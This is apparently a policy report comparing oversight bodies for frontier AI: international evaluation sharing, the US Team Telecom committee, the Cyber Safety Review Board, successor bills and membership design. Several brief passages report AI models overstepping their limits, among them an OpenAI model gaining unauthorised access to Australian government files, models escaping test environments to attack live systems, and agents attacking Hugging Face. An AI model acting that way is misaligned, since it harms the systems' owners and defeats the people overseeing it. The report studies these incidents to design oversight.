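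A duty to respond looks like the best of these options for the two public reports, because it requires neither clearance nor a representative. It would be too slow for a warning about one model, so such a warning has to go directly between institutes or security agencies.

### Objections from secrecy and sovereignty

Attackers can learn what works from detailed test results, and a developer that obtains the test questions can train its model on them. To address these risks, Canada's institute has proposed "selective disclosure". Evaluators would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous data, such as material on chemical weapons or working techniques for bypassing safeguards.

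This is a good rule for publication, but it is less useful to a national cyber agency, which may need the withheld details to protect the water plants. Governments therefore also need secure channels like the one Britain and Canada have agreed to use. Those channels exclude most of the world, including countries whose plants may have the same controllers.

The sovereignty objection is that a government should control who examines its companies' models. According to Mint, a senior American official said the White House wanted time to secure US systems before partners received new models. The concern is reasonable because each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a leaked model could be used to find security flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

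However, while allies wait, those that use the same software remain exposed, and the models can cause harm abroad. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. A fixed limit on the American head start would address much of the US concern and let allies plan. The June executive order already sets a 30-day limit on the government's own early access.

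These four bodies make no binding rules, so Trump's objection that worldwide AI regulation is a "globalist scheme" does not apply well to them. Even a duty to respond would still let a government reject every finding, as long as it gave its reasons.

Smaller countries have a different worry about sovereignty, because they may have to rely on tests that larger ones designed. The joint exercise partly addressed this by including tasks that Kenya contributed and by testing agents in languages such as Kiswahili and Telugu, for which developers have less data than for English.

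## Team Telecom: what changed when an informal US committee got a chair, deadlines and a written mandate

Team Telecom, a group of US departments that reviews foreign-owned telecom companies for security risks, worked informally for about twenty years until President Trump gave it a chair, deadlines and a written mandate in April 2020. It has a longer record than most of the AI oversight bodies described so far, which are only a few years old and cannot yet show what difference a written mandate makes.

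To provide telecom services between the United States and another country, a company needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecom regulator, under Section 214 of the Communications Act. According to Taft's *Team Telecom's Laser-Sharp Focus on China*, the FCC typically refers an application to Team Telecom if foreign investors hold 10% or more of the company. Team Telecom then advises the FCC to approve the application, reject it or attach conditions.

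### The informal group

The Justice Department (with the FBI), the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security jointly led the old group. If an application worried them, they usually negotiated a mitigation agreement, in which the company promised, for example, to guard its network against foreign surveillance.

In June 2020 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on how Team Telecom had overseen Chinese state-owned carriers. The subcommittee found that the group had no formal authority and few staff, that its reviews had no time limit, and that officials rarely visited the companies. The report came out two months after Trump's order, but it assessed only the informal group that the order replaced.

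FCC records show how long the carriers operated under these conditions. Oriishi's *What Does Formalizing Team Telecom Mean for Telecommunications Licensees in the U.S.?* analyses more than 4,000 licence applications from January 2001 to April 2022.

| Carrier | FCC granted the licences | Mitigation agreement | What the FCC did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom Americas | 2001 and 2002 | 2007 | Revoked them in October 2021 |
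| China Unicom Americas | 2002 | None | Revoked them in January 2022 |
| Pacific Networks and its subsidiary ComNet | 2009 | 2009 | Revoked them in March 2022 |
| China Mobile USA | Never (it applied in 2011) | None | Rejected the application in May 2019 |

China Telecom's 2007 agreement stayed the same for fourteen years. Agreements from that period had few provisions, most of them broad, so officials had little to check. The Chinese carriers later launched services that nobody had foreseen during the negotiations, but Team Telecom could not reopen an agreement just because it was out of date. It had to wait until a carrier applied for something new, which is how it had obtained the China Telecom agreement.

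China Unicom was harder still to deal with. Team Telecom officials acknowledged to Senate investigators that they had no formal legal basis for reviewing a licence, or recommending its revocation, if the company had never signed an agreement. This may help explain why the China Mobile review took seven years. Rejecting China Mobile would have raised the question of why two other state-owned carriers could keep their licences, according to a Los Angeles Times account that Oriishi cites. A deadline would have forced officials to answer sooner, but would not have given them the authority they lacked.

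Still, the old group started checking existing licences around 2012. From 2014 it asked the FCC to revoke fifteen licences because companies had broken their agreements. The FCC revoked twelve, and the companies gave up the other three.

### What the order put in writing

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 13913* (2020) makes the Attorney General the chair of Team Telecom. The Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security are the other members, and the president can add more. The order also lists eleven officials as advisers, including the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretaries of State, Treasury and Commerce.

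A review begins with questions to the applicant. Once the chair decides the answers are complete, the committee has 120 days to judge whether the licence would pose a risk and whether standard conditions would deal with it. If standard conditions would not be enough, the committee has another 90 days for a second assessment. The intelligence director must deliver a written threat assessment that includes the intelligence agencies' views within the first 30 days.

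Under the order, when departments disagree, senior officials first look for consensus. If they fail, the members vote, and the chair breaks a tie. Before a serious step, such as recommending revocation, the chair must send the advisers the available analysis and give them 21 days to object. The advisers have no vote, but if the members vote on such a step, the president learns of any objection at least 15 days before the FCC gets the recommendation.

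The committee may seek information from applicants, licence holders and anyone else. The order sets no fine for refusing, but if an applicant stops answering, the committee can extend the review or recommend that the FCC dismiss the application. Companies' submissions stay within the member and adviser agencies, with exceptions for courts, law enforcement, the committee that reviews foreign investment (CFIUS), and other government bodies that promise not to pass them on. The committee can show the FCC classified evidence without showing it to the company.

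Team Telecom's rules specify what the intelligence agencies must write, for whom and by when. The founding announcement of the TRAINS Taskforce contains nothing as specific, and does not identify who should receive a worrying test result.

But the order gives the Justice Department a great deal of power. The department chairs the committee, pays for it, provides its administrative support and breaks its ties. Bressie (2020), a lawyer who had represented China Mobile's US arm, objected to this and to deadlines with "significant loopholes". His former client had an obvious interest, but he was right about the deadlines. The chair decides when the 120 days begin. The order mentions extensions only for applicants who don't answer, whereas the FCC's version of the rule lets the executive branch extend both periods at its discretion, though it must publish a notice each time, so outsiders can count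 the extensions.

### What followed

#### Agreements and revocations

Oriishi's figures cover the two years after the order as well as the two decades before it.

| | 2001–2010 | 2011 to April 2020 | April 2020 to April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications the FCC granted | 3,237 | 978 | 76 |
| Those with a mitigation agreement | 34 (1%) | 80 (8%) | 17 (22%) |
| Licences the FCC revoked | 0 | 12 | 6 |
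| Licences with an agreement that companies gave up | 2 | 19 | 42 |

The agreements also grew longer, from a few pages in the 2000s to ten or more, and began to cover equipment suppliers as well as data. But the share of new licences with agreements had already risen eightfold before the order, so the later increase may continue an older trend. The last column is based on only 76 licences.

The China Unicom case is the best evidence that the order mattered. China Telecom had broken its agreement, which was one of the FCC's reasons for revoking its licences, and the old group could have requested revocation on that ground. It could not have done so for China Unicom, which had no agreement. Oriishi found no earlier case of the FCC revoking such a licence on security grounds. The order lets the committee reopen an existing licence by majority vote, although the Justice Department's *Committee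 for the Assessment of Foreign Participation* describes this power as covering only licences the agencies had already reviewed.

The 42 licences that companies gave up are weaker evidence. The FCC recorded 31 of them as "voluntary surrender", and Oriishi treats these as a sign that the formal committee can end licences more easily, including those of companies with no link to China. But Oriishi also notes that in 2020 the Justice Department was reviewing its lower-risk agreements to end the unnecessary ones, and considers this the most likely origin of the surrenders. If so, many of these companies may have posed little risk, and some may have stopped using their licences.

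#### Review times

Plotinsky (2023), in *How Team Telecom Can Conduct Faster Reviews in No-Risk Cases*, estimated that a "120-day" review often takes six to eight months, because the 120 days do not start until the applicant has answered the first round of questions. The committee rarely uses the additional 90 days. Plotinsky ran the Justice Department office that handles these reviews and helped to draft the order, then went into private practice, where his clients want quicker decisions. He could be biased in either direction, and records of individual cases would be better evidence.

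Six to eight months is much shorter than the seven years China Mobile waited, but that case was extreme. The FCC granted China Telecom's first licence in 2001, 37 days after the application, without an agreement or any objection from the departments. Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of a security review. The deadlines do offer some assurance that a difficult case will not sit untouched for years.

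The committee's deadlines do not bind the FCC. It took about eighteen months to revoke China Telecom's licences after the recommendation.

#### Monitoring

On 8 January 2026 the FCC announced a settlement with Marlink, a satellite operator that had given foreign employees access without notifying the Justice Department. The department referred the case to the FCC, which investigated. Marlink agreed to pay $175,000 and adopt a compliance plan, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

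Regulatory and Compliance's *Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation* calls this settlement the first enforcement of a Team Telecom agreement. That seems to conflict with the twelve licences that the FCC had revoked over broken agreements by 2019, unless "enforcement" means a case that ends in a payment. The settlement suggests that the FCC now has a response between doing nothing and closing a company's service. A monitor that could only close services would probably overlook many small breaches.

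The order did not give the committee power to punish companies. Morgan Lewis' *First-of-Its-Kind Enforcement Action Portends FCC's Expanded National Security Role* (2026) contrasts Team Telecom with CFIUS, which can enforce its own agreements, whereas Team Telecom has to persuade the FCC that a company broke its promises. This works because the FCC writes those promises into the licence as conditions, as Mayer Brown (2026) explains, and can then enforce them under the Communications Act.

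### Other reasons for the change

Tension with China is the most obvious alternative explanation. The FCC rejected China Mobile's application in 2019, a year before the order, citing growing concern about Chinese hacking and economic espionage. It also hinted then that China Telecom and China Unicom should lose their licences. Within two weeks of the order, the executive branch recommended revoking China Telecom's licence. That was too soon for a 120-day review to have produced the recommendation, so officials must have prepared most of the case under the old arrangement.

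The Justice Department had also changed its staffing in early 2018, when it created a team to monitor compliance with Team Telecom and CFIUS agreements, separate from the officials who review applications. Six of the twelve revocations between 2014 and 2019 came in that team's first two years. The number is small, and some of the cases may have started earlier, but the timing suggests that having people with time to check agreements made a difference before the committee had a written mandate.

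The FCC's own rules are harder to separate from the order. FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly had called for reform since 2015, according to Nextgov's *Executive Order Lays Out Timelines for National Security Reviews* (2020), and the FCC had worked on deadlines until the 2016 election. Team Telecom also asked the FCC in 2016 to collect more information from applicants. Pillsbury's *Executive Order Establishes New Committee to Review Foreign Investment in Communications Companies* (2020) noted that the resulting proceeding was still open in April 2020.

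An FCC spokesperson told Nextgov that it had made sense to wait for the order before finishing the rules, so the order seems to have ended a stalemate between the regulator and its advisers. Later in 2020 the FCC adopted the 120-day and 90-day periods itself. It also gave Team Telecom 30 days to send an applicant any tailored questions, according to *FCC Unanimously Approves Initial Phase of Team Telecom Modernization*.

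The order's deadlines did not cover the period before the review clock starts, and applicants used to wait weeks or months for Team Telecom's first questions. Mondaq's *Team Telecom Streamlining Procedures Take Effect* describes a later FCC procedure under which applicants answer a standard set of questions when they apply, which should shorten that period.

Given these explanations, the order mattered less than its timing suggests. Worries about China motivated the best-known revocations, and the Justice Department's team provided staff to monitor agreements. The order probably contributed the authority to reopen old licences, a way to settle disputes, and deadlines that the FCC could copy into its rules. With the same mandate but no monitoring staff, Team Telecom might well have neglected the Chinese carriers' agreements for another decade.

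### A licence makes companies answer

The FCC does not act on the applications it refers to Team Telecom until it has the committee's recommendation. A company that ignores the committee's questions therefore cannot start the service it has applied to offer. This delay costs the company money, so officials don't need to threaten a fine.

This leverage continues after approval. Section 214 licences have no expiry date, and the committee can review one again even if it raised no concerns the first time. CFIUS gives companies more certainty because it normally cannot reopen a deal it has cleared. Plotinsky suggests that companies with low-risk applications should be able to request a 30-day review, or to skip the review and accept a greater chance of a later one.

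Officials with this kind of leverage are also tempted to ask for more. Team Telecom's standard conditions include vetting foreign employees who have access to a network and banning certain Chinese equipment. Plotinsky notes that many such measures have no clear connection to the foreign investment that prompted the review. They may improve security, but they make some foreign-owned companies pay for protections that their American-owned rivals are not required to have.

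Team Telecom's lessons apply only partly to frontier AI, mainly because most developers need no licence to train or release a model. If a similar committee asked a developer about its water-plant test, the developer could decline to answer and release the model anyway, because no application would be waiting for the committee's approval. The government could still threaten export controls, as it did with Anthropic, but that is a drastic response to an unanswered question. Some of the bills before Congress would require approval for new models, which would put the government in a position closer to the FCC's.

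Other parts of the order would work without a licence, since they bind only the government. The president could require the intelligence director to write a threat assessment within 30 days of receiving a developer's test result, and could name the official who settles disagreements between departments. Both rules would fit naturally in the Super Intelligence Force, because the intelligence director already chairs it.

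The deadlines would need to be much shorter for AI. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and released Mythos 5.1 to partners about five months later, in September. A committee that took six to eight months to review the first model would still have been reviewing it when the second was released.

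## The US Cyber Safety Review Board: officials and company experts investigating together

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) brought US officials and private-company experts together to investigate major cyberattacks. Team Telecom, by contrast, deals with companies only as applicants and licence holders. The CSRB completed three reviews between 2022 and 2024. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, during a fourth review, and had not replaced them by late November 2026. The board is still the nearest US precedent for an AI incident review board, and two bills in Congress would create a successor that covers AI.

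### Members and powers

President Biden called for the board in Executive Order 14028 in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened it in February 2022. Its model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, according to Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*

DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) let the director of CISA, the cyber-security agency, appoint up to 20 members. The Defense and Justice departments, DHS, CISA, the NSA and the FBI each had at least one seat. The other members came from the private sector, including cyber-security and software companies. DHS exempted the board from the law on federal advisory committees, which normally requires open meetings, because members would handle sensitive material.

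The board started with fifteen members. According to SC Media, they included Rob Joyce, the NSA's director of cybersecurity, and Wendi Whitmore, an executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Robert Silvers, a DHS under secretary, chaired the board, and Heather Adkins, a vice president at Google, was deputy chair. CISA provided the staff. If hackers had attacked the water plants, an NSA official who knew the group and a company expert who had seen its code on customers' networks could have shared what they knew in one meeting.

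Despite its strong membership, the board had weak powers. Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that it could not issue subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents) and relied on "voluntary cooperation". Only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign it an incident. Its recommendations were not binding, although CISA pointed to its "direct path" to the secretary and the president in *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)*.

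### The Microsoft review

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) lists victims in 22 organisations, among them the Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

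The hackers used a stolen signing key, which Microsoft's systems use to check that a login is genuine. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and had meant to retire it in March 2021. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw made it work for government and business accounts too. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, but when the board finished its report, the company still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

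The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion through an alert its staff had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which analysed a log of access to mailboxes. Microsoft offered this log only with a premium licence, so a victim with a cheaper one could not have run the same check.

The homeland security secretary announced the review on 11 August 2023. The board interviewed 20 organisations, including other large cloud providers, and found that those providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft gave briefings and written answers, and the board's leaders thanked the company for its "full cooperation". They also reported full cooperation from the intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

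#### Who stepped aside

Google competes with Microsoft in cloud services, so Adkins had a conflict of interest. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, signed the report as deputy chair in her place. Adkins evidently kept the post, because she received a second term in it in May 2024, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DHS, CISA Name New Cyber Safety Review Board Members*. She probably recused herself from the review.

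Replacing one leader was simple because other board members had similar expertise, but deciding how far recusal should go is harder. Several members worked for companies that, like Microsoft, sell security products, and excluding every competitor would have removed much of the private-sector expertise the board was meant to provide.

#### Findings and results

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft. It judged the company's security culture inadequate and criticised its public statements. In September 2023 Microsoft had published a blog post giving a likely cause for the theft of the key. The company admitted to the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but corrected it only on 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about a correction and before the board published its findings.

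The report, published in April 2024, recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan for security reforms with specific dates, and that the company consider delaying new features until security had improved. It said all cloud providers should supply basic logs at no extra charge, which would let more customers detect intrusions as the State Department did, and should notify victims more effectively. It also said the government should update its programme for approving cloud services and be able to re-examine a service after a serious incident.

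CISA planned to write practices for major cloud providers in line with the board's recommendations, according to IAPP's *US Cyber Safety Review Board recommends security improvements for cloud service providers* (2024). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified.

Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, credited Microsoft with significant effort on security and mentioned its Secure Future Initiative. He wrote this within days of the report's release, so Microsoft must have started some of that work before the report came out. The review may still have encouraged it, because Microsoft had known since August that the board was investigating. It is hard to say more about the review's influence, because the board lost its members before it could check which promises Microsoft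 had kept.

### The two earlier reviews

The board's first two reviews were less confrontational. One dealt with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, and the other with Lapsus$, a hacking group that broke into many companies. Neither focused on the failings of one powerful company.

At a Senate hearing in January 2024, Wheeler (2024) described these as simple investigations. The Lapsus$ review, for example, drew attention to missing or outdated multifactor authentication, the extra login step that often uses a code on a phone. This advice was useful but not new. Wheeler acknowledged that a new institution has good reasons to start with simple cases, because they help it build trust.

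The record is consistent with this defence, since the board investigated Microsoft after two easier reviews and got its cooperation. However, Biden's order had told the board to begin with the SolarWinds intrusions of 2020, in which Russian hackers got into several federal agencies, and the board reviewed Log4j instead. A SolarWinds review would have examined the government's own defences as well as those of several companies, so the change also spared some of the officials who oversaw the board from scrutiny.

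### Criticisms and replies

Conflicts of interest were the most serious objection to the board's design. In 2025, after the dismissals, Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, asked DHS to review the board's structure before appointing new members. Hanson reports that he warned of "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest". Adkins's apparent recusal suggests that members managed conflicts, but outsiders could not easily check how. Publishing the reason for each recusal would have addressed much of Garbarino's complaint.

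A conflict of interest can bias members for or against the company under review. A member who works for a competitor may want a harsh report, while an expert who hopes to work for the company may want a mild one. Officials have interests too, because the government was a victim of the Microsoft intrusion and one of Microsoft's largest customers.

Defenders of including private experts answer that these experts know things officials don't, because they have built the kind of system that failed and have seen the same attackers in other companies' networks. Their presence may also make it easier for a company to speak frankly to the board. The Microsoft review supports the first point better than the second, because Microsoft sells to the government and so has a strong reason to cooperate with officials whether or not private experts are on the board.

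The board learned a great deal about Microsoft without subpoena power because the company cooperated. That is weak evidence that other companies would do the same, especially after seeing how harshly the board treated Microsoft. Their lawyers could reasonably advise them to give shorter answers to similar questions.

Members also had full-time jobs elsewhere, which limited the time they could give to an investigation. Before the board opened, Tatyana Bolton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, predicted that "timelines alone" would make a cyber version of the air-crash investigator almost impossible (R Street Institute, *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*). Her prediction was too pessimistic, as the Microsoft review took about seven months, while air-crash investigations can last years. But seven months would be slow for AI, because a developer may have replaced the model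 by then.

Herr (2024) told the same Senate hearing that the board was not in its final form. The first US body for investigating aviation accidents dates from the 1920s, and the modern one took shape in the 1970s, after long disputes over its membership, size and independence. On this view, the board's part-time members and reliance on voluntary evidence were problems to fix in a young institution. DHS had already drafted *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* in April 2023 to give the board a basis in law, but Congress passed no such bill.

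### The dismissal and the empty board

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, DHS dismissed the board's members and described this as cost-cutting. They had been reviewing Salt Typhoon, a China-linked hacking campaign that broke into US telecom networks. Four Democratic senators wrote that the dismissal "effectively terminated" the review on 20 January, while Rosenzweig dates it to the 21st. The senators asked DHS to re-establish the board, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

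The savings were probably small compared with the loss to the public, which never received the board's independent account of how the Salt Typhoon hackers got in. The board already had members with clearance and access to the agencies that knew most about the hackers.

Computer failures in November 2026 exposed another gap in the government's current capabilities. Within six days, Microsoft's email service faltered worldwide, the aviation regulator halted departures nationwide, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking, and the NSA's classified internal network went offline. Officials did not attribute any of the failures to hackers. Senator Mark Warner blamed a rush to patch flaws that AI was exposing.

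Hanson found that the explanations did not all fit Warner's theory. Microsoft, for instance, traced its failure to a defect from July, and the NSA cited routine maintenance. Each organisation explained its own failure, but no federal agency published an account covering all of them. The old board might not have done so either. Its charter covered incidents that cause serious harm, whether or not a hacker was involved, but none of its completed reviews concerned an accident.

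Reviving the board would not require a new law, because the administration could appoint members. But the officials who would normally press for this are not in place. Rosenzweig wrote on 20 November that the White House had no National Cyber Director, and CISA has had no confirmed director since January 2025.

### Two bills for a successor

Both bills would extend the board's work to AI. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced one in September 2026. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) links it to incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked live systems. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the other, the ROOT CAUSE Act, in November (*US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, Infosecurity Magazine).

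| | CSRB | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | DHS, with staff from CISA | Independent, but coordinates with the Commerce Secretary | Inside CISA |
| Members | Up to 20 officials and private experts | Five people confirmed by the Senate for five years, at most three from one party | To follow rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Choice of cases | Three senior officials could assign them | Major incidents, near misses and failures of oversight | Majority vote of the board, using published criteria |
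| Evidence | Voluntary cooperation | Subpoenas | To follow rules on access to information |
| Legal blame | None | None | None |

Markey argues for an independent board on the grounds that companies have little incentive to disclose their own failures. AI developers allow some outside investigation, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but they control its scope, terms and duration. The OpenAI breach that Australia's prime minister disclosed in September is an example of what can happen when a company is the first to investigate itself. According to Johnson, the breach happened in June, but OpenAI learned of it only in August. The prime minister said the company notified his government on 10 September by emailing a general inbox.

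A review board would not have sped up that warning, because it investigates after the event. Faster warnings would require a separate duty to report. Representative Nathaniel Moran's June 2026 AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. In the most serious cases, the department would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

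A subpoena is of little use if a company has already deleted the record of what its agents did. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes a July bill that would require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records. Together with Markey's subpoenas, this rule would let a board reconstruct an AI agent's actions without relying on the company's summary.

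An AI board could copy the CSRB's method more easily than its mix of members. Few companies build frontier models, so a company expert would usually be investigating a direct rival and might see its trade secrets. Recusal worked for Adkins, but an AI board might have to recuse most of its industry members from every case. Markey's design avoids much of this problem by giving five members a technical staff of engineers, malware analysts and forensic specialists. Company experts could still give evidence as witnesses.

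The ban on legal blame is meant to encourage candour, and reports can still be critical under it. Neither board could find a company liable, but the CSRB also lacked that power and still published a severe account of Microsoft's mistakes. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes the voluntary system that Markey's bill adds for reporting near misses anonymously. This system could bring in cases like an AI agent that reached a water plant's controllers but changed nothing, though anonymity would again be hard to keep with so few developers.

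The ROOT CAUSE Act would let board members vote to open a review, so they could examine an incident that embarrassed the administration without waiting for an official to assign it. Placing the board inside CISA weakens this advantage, because CISA would be investigating incidents it was partly responsible for preventing.

Both bills were in committee in November and will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027. Silvers, the CSRB's former chair, told Hanson that many people in cyber security hope the new Congress will take up the Luttrell and Torres proposal. A law would make a board harder to abolish than the CSRB was, and fixed terms might protect its members. But a law would not guarantee that members are appointed. Congress also established CISA by law, and the agency has gone almost two years without a confirmed director.

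## Membership compared: chairs, secretariats, security seats and civil-society seats

The table shows who fills the main positions on each body. "Not published" means the government has announced the body but not given that detail.

| Body | Type and legal basis | Chair | Secretariat | Security seats | Civil-society seats | Industry seats | Foreign or international input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
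| TRAINS Taskforce (US) | Testing group; agency announcement | CAISI, now CAISSI | Not published | NSA, CISA, other Defense offices, weapons laboratories | None | None | Through CAISI, which belongs to the network of institutes |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Policy committee; presidential announcement and charter | Director of National Intelligence, with three vice chairs | Not published | The chair and Pentagon leaders | None; consultation promised | None | None known |
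| Prime Minister's AI Taskforce (UK) | Policy and delivery group; government decision | Lord Vallance | Prime Minister's office | Not published | Not published | Not published | None known |
| AI Cabinet Committee (UK) | Ministerial committee; Prime Minister's decision | Prime Minister | Not published | Not published | None | None | None known |
| Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (UK) | Regulators' forum; voluntary | Not a minister | Small shared staff | None | None | None | None known |
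| AI Board (EU) | Board attached to a regulator; AI Act | A member state's representative | AI Office | None permanent | None | None | Can invite outside experts |
| Scientific panel (EU) | Advisory; AI Act | Chair and vice-chair | European Commission | None | None; individual experts | None; members can't work for AI providers | Ten members from outside the EU and associated countries |
| Advisory forum (EU) | Advisory; AI Act | Two elected co-chairs | European Commission | ENISA, the cyber agency | Yes | Yes | None fixed |
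| AI Strategic Headquarters (Japan) | Ministerial committee; AI Promotion Act | Prime Minister | Cabinet Office | Defence minister, among all ministers | None | None; company executives on its expert panel | Informal, through an expert on the UN panel |
| J-AISI's council of ministries (Japan) | Policy committee of officials; charter | None named | Cabinet Office | Police, defence, national-security and cyber offices | None | None | Through J-AISI, which belongs to the network of institutes |
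| International AI Safety Report | Advisory; began at a summit | Yoshua Bengio | UK AISI and Mila | None | Comment on drafts | Comment on drafts | Advisers from more than 30 countries and organisations |
| Network of institutes | Testing group; agreement between members | Britain coordinates | Britain coordinates | None listed | None | None | Nine countries and the EU |
| UN scientific panel | Advisory; General Assembly decision | Two co-chairs | UN digital office | None | None; individual experts | None; individual experts | 40 experts, at most two per nationality |
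| Five Eyes ministers | Ministers' meeting; communiqués | Australia in 2026 | Not published | All members | None | None | Five countries |
| Team Telecom (US) | Licence review committee; executive order | Attorney General | Justice Department | Justice, Defense and Homeland Security | None | None | None known |
| Cyber Safety Review Board (US) | Incident review board; executive order and charter | Homeland Security official, with a deputy from Google | CISA | NSA, FBI, CISA, Defense and others | None reserved | Yes | None known |

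Security agencies have seats on all the American and Japanese bodies, while only the EU's advisory forum reserves seats for civil society. Comparing countries can't show which arrangement works better, because the countries also differ in their laws, budgets and how much developers need their goodwill. A change in one body's membership is better evidence, since more of the other conditions stay the same.

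Research on other interagency groups helps a little. GAO's *Managing for Results* (2014) examines four US groups that earlier GAO audits had found successful. They dealt with homelessness, former prisoners, rental housing and the schooling of military families' children. GAO interviewed their members and two panels of award-winning officials, then reported approaches that more than one group had used. It studied no unsuccessful groups, so the same approaches may be just as common among those. GAO also left out groups that respond to emergencies, which experts say need a different kind of collaboration. Its findings therefore apply better to a committee that plans for AI risks than to one that responds to emergencies such as an escaped agent.

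### One chair, vice chairs or co-chairs

With a single chair, developers have one person to warn and members have someone who can settle disputes. But the chair's department also gains influence over the group's agenda and its close decisions.

Team Telecom had joint leadership until 2020 and has since had a single chair, who casts the deciding vote in a tie. The order that created the chair also introduced deadlines and a written mandate, so the chair's own effect cannot be isolated.

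TRAINS, which the head of CAISI chairs, shows the risk of relying on one chair. The White House removed Collin Burns after four days as head of CAISI, and Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. The other agencies on the taskforce lost their chair over a matter that had little to do with them. A vice chair from another agency, such as the Energy Department, could have kept the joint work going, though there is no public record of how much the turnover disrupted it.

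The US Interagency Council on Homelessness uses a vice chair to provide continuity. The law requires it to elect a chair and a vice chair from its 19 member agencies each year. From 2010 until GAO's study, the vice chair always became chair the following year, and both posts went only to four departments that ran significant homelessness programmes. Officials told GAO that knowing the next chair in advance helped the two leaders agree on short-term goals. The EU's AI Board is about to lengthen its chair's term from six months to two years, so its members will be able to compare short and long terms.

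#### Co-chairs from a security and a civilian ministry

The closest precedent for pairing a security ministry with a civilian one is the group on children of military families. The US Defense and Education departments co-chair the group and take turns hosting its meetings, each chaired by an official from the host department. A Defense official told GAO that this gave both departments a sense of ownership.

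Education officials found military ranks and terminology hard to follow, so the group wrote a protocol for communication between the two departments. It explains whom to contact at each level and what a request for information should contain, including the deadline and the reason. An AI body with an intelligence co-chair would probably need a similar protocol, because a consumer regulator may not know what it can ask an intelligence agency for.

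By May 2013, according to a Defense official, 47 states had signed a compact that made it easier for these children to change schools. This is a good result, but the work needed little secrecy and the two departments wanted much the same thing. Frontier AI could set co-chairs against each other. If the intelligence co-chair wanted to keep quiet about the water-plant code while spies watched the foreign group seeking it, and the civilian co-chair wanted to warn the plants immediately, their disagreement alone could delay the warning.

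GAO's earlier audits found that some agencies struggled with shared leadership because it was unclear how it would work in practice. A rule for breaking ties would help, but it would give one co-chair more authority than the other unless someone outside the group decides. For urgent warnings, a chair from one side and a vice chair from the other looks safer than co-chairs, provided the vice chair can act when the chair is absent or has a conflict of interest. GAO's cases include no dispute of this kind, so this preference rests on argument.

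Formal titles may matter less than how leaders work together. As a 2015 deadline for ending veterans' homelessness approached, the housing and veterans' secretaries chose to lead their council as equal co-chairs, although one was officially vice chair. The number of homeless veterans had fallen by about 24% between 2010 and 2013. GAO does not attribute this decline to the council's leadership, and other causes, such as spending on housing, could explain much of it.

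### How many members

Each new member brings knowledge but leaves the others less time to speak. About forty officials attended the one-hour meeting that prepared for Japan's AI Strategy Promotion Council in April 2026, so each would have had about a minute and a half if everyone had spoken.

Three of the four groups that GAO studied started small. The Reentry Council, which helps people leaving prison, grew out of talks between six departments and later had 20 members. Early on, its staff looked for easy successes, publishing short papers to correct misunderstandings such as the belief that federal rules ban everyone with a conviction from public housing. Justice Department officials said that housing authorities in cities including New York and New Orleans later reconsidered their admissions policies.

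The council kept working after it grew, which is evidence against a simple rule that smaller groups do better. It divided its work among subcommittees led by officials from different departments, with health officials, for example, leading on health care. The Attorney General chaired an annual meeting, and a staff-level group met monthly. The EU's advisory forum, which has 174 members, has also begun to split into smaller groups.

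GAO's evidence favours starting with the most affected agencies and adding others later, but it does not identify an ideal number. A small founding group can also leave out an agency that knows something important. TRAINS has grown in a similar way. NIST (2026) listed six members in March, counting the NSA and the Defense Department separately, and by May the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. No published evidence shows whether the larger group produces better evaluations.

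Senior members help only if they have something to do at the meetings. The homelessness council consistently met its goal of having at least three cabinet secretaries at every meeting. Officials told GAO that this made other people more likely to attend, because they could brief the secretaries. Japan's headquarters includes every minister, but their attendance achieves little in a ten-minute meeting.

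### Who provides the secretariat

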